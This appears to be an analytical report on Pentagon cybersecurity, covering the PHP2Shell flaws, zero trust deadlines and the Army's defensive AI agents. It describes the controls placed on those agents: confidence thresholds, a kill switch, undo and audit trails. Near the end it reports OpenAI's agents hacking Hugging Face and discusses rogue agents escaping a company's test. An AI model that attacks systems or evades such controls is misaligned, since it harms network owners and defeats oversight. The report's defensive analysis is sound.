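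The developers gave the patch early to companies that distribute PHP, on condition that they kept it secret until the release. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies spread after the company deleted it. The developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

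The Foundation complained that another company, Chainguard, had published software that already contained the fix early that morning. Attackers could then study the fix while most PHP users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's request for comment.

At least one attacker seems to have known about the flaws before the leak. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's researchers, who found an attempt dating from 17 October on one of their *honeypots*, decoy servers that record what attackers do. They could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaw. Someone may have disclosed it, or the attacker may have found it independently.

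Greig reported that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes how many administrators spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the patch and how to tell whether it had installed. An accurate inventory would have saved them much of that work.

The official patches covered only PHP 8.2 and later, so administrators with older versions would have to upgrade before they could install one. In a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 had versions that its developers no longer supported, and only 85,000 had the newest release from before the emergency. Cisco's security researchers estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a patch.

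### Few attacks, and one important claim

By late October attackers had succeeded only on a small scale. On 24 October an attacker ran code on a honeypot belonging to a security specialist at the AI company Perplexity, which had the PHP release immediately before the patched one. Wiz saw a limited number of attempts and knew of no working public exploit, though some partners had privately shown it exploits that worked against several kinds of target.

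Within days, CISA confirmed that attackers were using both flaws and gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches, according to Constantin's *PHP2Shell flaws exploited* (2026). Greig (2026) reported in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks by then. In one case, attackers obtained scrambled passwords and login secrets from a European government body, with signs that they had used an AI agent, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026).

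The case most relevant to Stanton's argument appears in *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), from the security company Dream. It describes an apparently Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers used the PHP flaws to run commands on a firewall, then exploited a Linux flaw to gain full control. They then concentrated on three servers in a "US government-affiliated environment", where they stole login credentials and explored the organization's directory of users and computers.

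Dream found Anthropic's coding agent and an AI hacking platform among the attackers' tools, but this does not show how much of the work AI did. Dream also has an interest in publicity because it made the discovery with its own AI product. It did not name the victim or the firewall's maker. CISA added the Linux flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 28 October. The listing supports Dream's claim that attackers were using the flaw, but it does not identify their targets.

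In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to what some people were calling "Black October". Fast patching may have prevented many attacks. But attackers do not seem to have compromised many of the hundreds of thousands of servers running unsupported versions, so the flaws were probably also hard to exploit.

The computer scientist Steve Bagley has explained why, according to a summary that Tsai quotes. The attack has to reach the same "slot" on a server more than once, which is fairly easy on a test machine, but on a busy website other visitors' requests keep changing the order. A neglected old server that hardly anyone visits would behave more like the test machine, so it would be easier to attack. Dream's account may fit this explanation too, because a firewall's management page normally has few visitors.

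It is unclear whether the flaws affected any Defense Department site. The Department has so many networks that some probably use PHP, and it did not have to meet CISA's deadline.

### Which of Stanton's claims the events support

| Stanton's claim | Manpower Data Center breach | PHP flaws |
|---|---|---|
| The Department put off maintenance | Some support, though the nature of the flaw is unknown | No direct evidence about the Department |
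| AI can combine minor flaws into serious attacks | No evidence | Limited support from Dream's account |
| Zero-days have risen tenfold | No evidence | No evidence |
| Static defenses will not work | Little evidence | Evidence against the literal claim, because installing the patch closed the holes |

Dream's account describes chaining outside the laboratory, but it does not match Stanton's warning exactly, because the PHP flaws were critical rather than minor. A team that followed the old rule of fixing critical flaws first would have blocked this attack by patching PHP, provided the firewall's maker had supplied the patch in time. The PHP case also shows more generally that AI can make a neglected problem urgent, even one known for years, by revealing how to exploit it.

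The center had discovered the personnel breach eight weeks before Stanton's speech, and as the head of DCDC he presumably knew about it, so the speech was not really a prediction of that event either. He may even have had it in mind when he spoke of "potential peril", although the reports of his speech do not mention the breach.

Two events cannot show how often intruders get into the Department's networks, or whether AI has made break-ins more common. To measure the effect of maintenance, researchers would need to compare neglected systems with well-kept ones that faced similar attacks, but break-ins that a patch prevented rarely make the news. It is unclear whether officials have confirmed any later intrusion into Defense Department systems.

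## What the Department is doing: patching, zero trust and defensive agents

In September, Stanton promised "no more" deferred patches. As head of DCDC, he already had the authority to order people across the network to install them.

### Patching after "no more"

The Department has been ordering patches since the late 1990s, so another order would not change much by itself. Ending the delays in patching would also require a firm deadline, an outage that the local commander has agreed to, staff to do the work, and money to replace whatever the patch breaks. The trade reports of the speech mention none of these. There seems to have been no public order since the speech that sets a new deadline for the whole network.

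Some machines have no patch to install. MeriTalk reported that Davies said in June the Department still had mainframes, and programs "hard coded to operating systems that actually aren't even supported anymore". If the supply depot's ordering program is tied to one old system, somebody has to rewrite or replace it before any upgrade. Davies said the Department was reforming how it buys and sustains systems, and admitted that earlier modernization had often fallen short. In Nextgov/FCW's *Seizing the digital advantage at DOD* (2026), she said her office was moving away from being "just a policy shop". That change is right if the earlier policies failed mainly because nobody carried them out.

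By December the Department was also trying to secure old hardware in weapons and in "operational technology", the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and generators, according to *Pentagon turns cybersecurity focus to weapons systems, operational technology* (Bernstein, 2026). These systems can be harder to patch than an office server because patching them may mean stopping the equipment.

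Three weeks after Stanton's speech, the Defense Intelligence Agency rushed through a maintenance contract for its data centers. Officials had warned that the agency would otherwise "experience an immediate lapse" in the warranty on its core equipment, according to Vincent (2026) in *DIA makes fast-tracked data center maintenance award to avoid ‘eventual equipment failure’*. The contract covered equipment rather than patches, but an organization that treated upkeep as routine would not normally have to hurry to keep its warranty.

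Staffing is a more general problem. Mark Gorak, a senior official in Davies's office, said in November that the Department was 24,000 people short in a cyber workforce of about 240,000 (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*). A 10% staff shortage can reduce maintenance by much more than 10%. Suppose the depot needs ten administrators and has nine. If daily work such as restoring accounts and replacing failed disks takes eight people, only one is left for upgrades instead of two, so the depot does half as much maintenance.

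Funding does not seem to have changed since the warning. The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 went to Congress months before the speech, and three of the four main committees had revised it by August, according to McDougall's *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (2026). Congress was still working on the defense authorization act in October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce sent its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) to both armed services committees. On 15 November, six weeks into the fiscal year, the Senate's spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), was still a draft awaiting committee debate.

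Meanwhile, the Department was operating under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally holds spending at the previous year's level and prevents new projects from starting. The depot could keep paying for its existing support contract but probably could not begin replacing its ordering program. In a statement on the 2027 budget, the Senate Appropriations Committee told the Department that the best way to show arms manufacturers consistent demand "is consistent budgeting". Software maintenance would also benefit from consistent budgeting, because it never ends. The first full budget request that Stanton's warning could influence is the one for fiscal 2028, due in early 2027. Congress may not be generous, since *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) described a year of "public disagreements and frustrations" between lawmakers and the Pentagon.

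### Zero trust against one intrusion

Patching removes flaws, while zero trust is meant to limit what an intruder can do with the flaws that remain. Suppose an intruder steals an accounting clerk's password at a depot. On an old network, the intruder could log in as the clerk, find the ordering server, and use a minor flaw to read its settings, which contain an administrator's password. With that password, the intruder could get into another command's computers.

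Under zero trust, an intruder who has stolen a clerk's password first faces an identity check that requires more than the password. The check may require the clerk's physical card, and it may block a laptop that the Department did not issue or that has missed recent updates. The stolen password alone is then useless. But if the intruder takes control of the clerk's own laptop after the clerk has logged in, the check may not stop the intruder, because the card and the laptop are both genuine.

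The network's small zones, which engineers call microsegments, limit where the intruder can go next. The clerk's laptop can reach the accounting programs but not the ordering server. However, the accounting office needs the file that the ordering program sends every night, so some connection between the two zones has to stay open. An administrator who doesn't know about the file may close that connection and stop the payments, while one who knows only that something passes between the zones may leave too much open.

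The intruder also has to get past *policy enforcement points*, devices or programs that allow or refuse each request according to a set of rules. One of these might stop the clerk's account from being used to request the server's settings, or 10,000 records at midnight, but it will probably allow a request that resembles the clerk's normal work. Enforcement points also rely on software that has its own flaws. The attackers in Dream's account of the PHP flaws began by running commands on a firewall, a device meant to keep them out.

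If each of the three defenses independently stopped 90 percent of attempts, one attempt in 1,000 would succeed. An intruder who made ten attempts would have about a 1 percent chance of getting in, but an AI agent that made 1,000 would have a 63 percent chance. The real chance could be higher, because an administrator's stolen card might satisfy all three defenses at once. However, hundreds of failed attempts should attract attention if somebody is watching. Zero trust therefore gives defenders time to respond, but they still need to patch.

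*DISA boss highlights need for training, standardization* (Harper, 2026) reports that Stanton discussed these difficulties at a data conference in November. He listed the equipment operators have to configure and called the job "non-trivial". He said that expecting a combatant command to run such a complicated system in a fast-moving fight "is a dream" unless the Department also trains its people. A rule that is too loose lets in an intruder, and one that is too strict may keep a commander from seeing where the enemy is. Stanton said the Department was building the training alongside the networks.

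### Progress toward the 2027 deadline

The Department has given itself until the end of fiscal 2027, on 30 September 2027, to reach "target level", the lower of its two official levels of zero trust. DISA's own Thunderdome program met the requirements by early 2025. The remaining work is much larger:

| Work | Extent | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Target level" zero trust | Whole Department | September 2027 | No published total |
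| Shared identity system | Whole Department, up to secret | September 2027 | DISA seeking a prototype, November 2026 |
| Defense agencies' move to DODNet | 11 agencies | Zero trust due by September 2027 | More than 40,000 users moved by March 2026 |
| Combatant commands' move to DODNet | 11 commands, about 231,000 users | September 2028 | DISA arranging the contract, October 2026 |

The identity system may be the most worrying item, because the other defenses rely on it to identify who is making a request. Mitchell (2026), in *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security*, reported that DISA asked companies in November to propose a replacement. The existing system's user directories are fragmented, and a tool that lets people work across services causes "severe latency", or long delays. Older parts of the system also cannot use changing facts about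 a user to decide what to allow.

Companies had until 30 November to respond, which left ten months to choose one, build the prototype, test it and extend it to the Department. DISA also wants the change to cause no unscheduled downtime in systems that rely on the identity system. This is sensible because an identity system failure could lock out legitimate users everywhere, but it will slow the work.

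The combatant commands have nearly six times as many users as DISA had moved to DODNet by March. To finish on time, DISA would have to move an average of about 9,600 people a month in fiscal 2027 and 2028. Harper reported that DISA had asked companies for examples of similar projects with about 12,000 users, roughly a twentieth as many as the commands have. DISA has since concluded that only Leidos can do the job, according to Federal News Network's *DISA once again seeks to expand Leidos’ Enclave contract* (2026). Leidos's existing contract should save time, but the Department would have no obvious alternative if the company fell behind.

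Davies's directive presents the move to DODNet as the way to give the commands a zero trust network, but the move may finish a year after the zero trust deadline. Some commands may therefore have to either miss the deadline or spend money bringing old networks up to target level shortly before abandoning them.

Outsiders have little evidence for judging the Department's progress. In November GAO published *Cybersecurity*, a review of zero trust across the government. According to FedScoop's *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds* (2026), only five agencies had fully implemented the federal guidance: the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. Most of the large agencies had complete plans. The Department of Defense was not among the five, but it has its own strategy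 and deadline, so its absence is weak evidence about its progress.

In early December, *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks* (Bernstein, 2026) covered a reported data breach of Cloud One, the Air Force's shared cloud computing platform. Experts took it as a sign that zero trust "is a moving target, not an end state". How the intruders got in is unclear, so zero trust controls may have been missing, may have failed, or may even have limited the damage. The experts' point is sound in any case, because an organization that meets every requirement in September 2027 will soon start to fall behind if it stops maintaining its defenses.

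### What defensive agents would do

On the day of Stanton's speech, Graham (2026) reported in *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says* that Davies had argued for more automation, saying the Department had to use its "fantastically skilled people" much more effectively. The Department is short 24,000 of them, so it can hardly rely on hiring alone. But each new tool needs updates and trained operators, so it saves labor only if it does more work than it creates.

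The Army has gone further than most of the Department in building AI agents for defense. Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen service members and civilians. Lawrence (2026), in *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations*, reported that the task force started with agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and had since planned an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents. Human Cyber Protection Teams hunt for intruders and help secure networks.

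The agents first practice in a *sandbox*, an isolated test environment. People check their work, retrain them and later let them operate on the Army's part of the Defense Department network. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said it treated each agent like a human beginner, who is "only allowed to do so much", and would relax the limits gradually. So far, he said, none of the agents had strayed. The record is encouraging but short, and agents with narrow jobs have had few chances to do serious harm. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the command is still constantly adjusting how people supervise the agents. The task force is also sharing its tools with DCDC, so Stanton may soon have to decide whether agents trained on the Army's network are safe on the rest of the department's network.

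Project Griffin is a separate Army pilot that buys agents from industry. It grew out of an exercise in which technology companies met at the Pentagon to consider how to respond to thousands of autonomous cyberattacks at once. The Army identified about 20 useful capabilities from the exercise and chose three projects, AFCEA reported.

Griffin's agents would take in data from the Army's many network sensors, decide whether an alert was a real attack, and respond faster than a person could. They would act through existing security tools, including Microsoft's Defender antivirus program. At first they would have seven functions, ranging from temporary firewall blocks to patching. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the controls that the Army asked for:

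| Requirement | What it is for | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable confidence thresholds | An agent needs to be surer before it takes a more drastic step | Help when the agent is confident and wrong |
| Master kill switch | Stops the more serious pending actions within seconds | Reverse actions already taken |
| Undo function | Reverses the agents' commands | Restore the time that users lost |
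| Complete audit trail | Shows afterwards what each agent did | Prevent the mistake |

These controls work better for firewall blocks than for patches. An operator can lift a block quickly, but removing a patch may require restarting the machine and repairing data the new version has changed. The Army would be wise to let agents block traffic on their own well before it lets them install patches, even though the maintenance backlog needs patches most.

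Cost could limit the agents too. AI companies usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If examining each alert cost five cents and the sensors produced a million alerts a day (both invented figures), the bill would be about $18 million a year. Wayne Sok, who manages defensive cyber products for the Army, warned companies not to follow an impressive pilot with an inflated price. Sok also worried that attackers could take over the agents, in which case the Army would have "just made it worse".

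More than 100 companies or teams responded to the Army's request. In October it chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). That is tiny beside the $64.1 billion the Department requested for IT and cyber activities in fiscal 2025. Griffin seems to have no published results yet, so it is best regarded as an experiment.

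### The soldier's radio and the open flaw

Stanton objected to agents because one might make a change he did not understand and cut off an infantryman's radio in combat. But a flaw stays unpatched while people carefully test every change. Whether to use agents depends on how likely and how harmful each outcome is.

Let *a* be the chance that an automated change causes an outage, *m* the chance that a change tested by people causes one, and *O* the harm an outage would do. Let *w* be the chance that an intruder uses the flaw during the testing, and *I* the harm from the intrusion. Automation is the better choice when:

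(*a* − *m*) × *O* < *w* × *I*

The left side is the expected extra harm from outages, and the right side is the expected harm from waiting. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an automated change has a 2 percent chance of causing an outage and a tested one has a 0.5 percent chance. The chance of an intrusion during testing is 1 percent, and an intrusion does 50 units of harm. An outage does 1 unit of harm at the depot and 500 units on a combat radio link.

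| Situation | Extra harm from outages | Harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot's server | 0.015 | 0.5 | Automate |
| Combat radio link | 7.5 | 0.5 | Test first |
| Radio link, with automated changes as safe as tested ones | 0 | 0.5 | Automate |
| Radio link, with a 20 percent chance of intrusion during testing | 7.5 | 10 | Automate |

Stanton's caution makes sense for the radio link but would be harmful if the Department applied it to every server. The last row shows that if AI makes attackers fast enough, waiting becomes worse than a risky automated change, even for soldiers in combat. Stanton seems to accept this. In November he called AI an "accelerant poured onto everything for which we are responsible", and said the Department could not keep pace unless it automated configuration changes and used agents for defense.

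He wants to reach the third row, where automated changes are about as safe as tested ones. Standard architectures should help most. If the depots' servers differ in only ten settings with two options each, there can be 1,024 different arrangements, and a change that works on one may fail on another. If the Department allows only two arrangements, engineers can test both and then make the change everywhere.

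This is why Stanton said in November that the Department could not automate configuration changes without simplifying its networks. He asked his audience to imagine an automated change in the networks they were responsible for, and to let their minds "wander" over the consequences. According to AFCEA, he had said in August that operators who could not see how a network was put together could not define a "constraint model", the limits within which an agent may act.

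Standard designs would also make digital twins more useful, since engineers could build one accurate copy and use it to test changes for many networks. Each twin would still have to include any radios and satellite links that depend on the network.

Training is supposed to help operators notice when an agent is about to make a mistake. According to Vincent, Gorak said in November that all of the Department's cybersecurity roles would now require AI training. He also wants to hire people by testing them on a practice network instead of looking at their degrees, and suggested that candidates would need AI to finish within the strict time limit. The test should identify people who work well with agents, but some may lack the basic knowledge of code and networks that Stanton demands. A second test without AI would show whether they could tell when an agent was wrong.

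Stanton's engineering argument is persuasive, but the timing is a problem. The combatant commands may be using their old, varied networks until late 2028, and attackers can already automate. The Department could start with DODNet, where the machines are more alike, and let agents only recommend changes elsewhere until people have simplified the networks. That would leave the most neglected systems with the slowest defense for about two more years.

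### Critics of rapid adoption

While the Department's operators learn to control defensive agents, its other employees have been adopting commercial AI quickly. GenAI.mil, the Department's website for AI tools, opened in December 2025 and had reached more than 1.7 million users by late August, when it added versions of ChatGPT and Grok. Cody (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that this adoption gives foreign intelligence services more login credentials, stored files and software connections to attack. Cody also worries that employees will grow careless as the tools become familiar, because research has found that people often tell a chatbot more than they would tell a person or a questionnaire.

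Cody does not describe a breach of GenAI.mil, and some users might otherwise have pasted the same material into a less secure public chatbot. But the general point fits Stanton's warning. Every connection between an AI tool and an old system is one more thing to maintain, and a criminal or spy who steals one employee's login may find months of that employee's work in one place.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, support faster adoption and think the Department was right to clear away old barriers, but say it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it deploys. Its January 2026 strategy calls for adopting new frontier models within 30 days of release. In May the Department increased the number of AI suppliers approved for its most classified networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. A presidential memorandum in June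 made "assurance" (checking that AI is reliable and controllable) one of its four main aims but, according to Kane and Chaudhry, did not make any office responsible for it or direct money to it.

Under the 30-day rule, an organization with a 90-day patching cycle could adopt three new AI models, one after another, in the time it takes to install one update.

The Department does not seem to have answered these critics directly, but its policies are a partial answer. It has approved the new GenAI.mil tools for sensitive unclassified information, which required them to pass a security review. On 31 August Davies signed guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which sets procedures for developing software with AI, according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). Griffin's kill switch and audit trail show that the Army has thought about how its own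 agents might fail. Officials also argue that refusing to use AI would put the military at a disadvantage against enemies who use it.

That last argument is strong for agents that defend a network but weaker for a chatbot that drafts memos, since slower memos don't help an enemy's hackers. The policies also do not fully meet Kane and Chaudhry's objection, because someone still has to test each new model within 30 days and the Department is already short of people who could do it.

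### Does it matter whether an intrusion is deliberate?

In November, Stanton said that the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face had been "eye-opening" for people in his field. But he did not think the Pentagon needed separate defenses against commercial AI models that go rogue. "It doesn't matter if it was intentional or not," he told DefenseScoop, because the same defenses keep an AI system out in either case.

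He is mostly right about attacks from outside. Patches work against both spies and runaway AI agents, and an identity check can refuse an unknown laptop regardless of who or what is using it. This helps the Department, which is already struggling to pay for one set of defenses.

Choosing what to defend first is harder. DCDC concentrates on the systems that important military tasks depend on, partly because an enemy would want to disrupt them. A runaway agent might have no military aim and attack the depot's server only because it is easy to get into. Defenders who prioritize by guessing the attacker's aims could overlook that server.

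The response afterwards may also depend on who or what was responsible. If it was a foreign government, the United States can threaten it, and Cyber Command can strike back at its hackers. Threats are unlikely to deter an agent that escaped from a company's test, and the quickest fix may be to call the company and ask it to shut the agent down. If officials mistook an accident for a deliberate attack, they might retaliate against a government that had done nothing.

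Stanton's claim is weakest for AI that is already inside the networks. He was talking about keeping systems from "gaining access", but the Department has given commercial models access to its most highly classified networks, and the Army is letting agents work on its own networks. These models and agents have valid credentials and permission to be there, so patches and identity checks may not stop them, though zero trust would still limit where they could go. Beyond that, the Army is relying on confidence thresholds, a kill switch and an undo function, which control its own agents and would not stop an intruder's.
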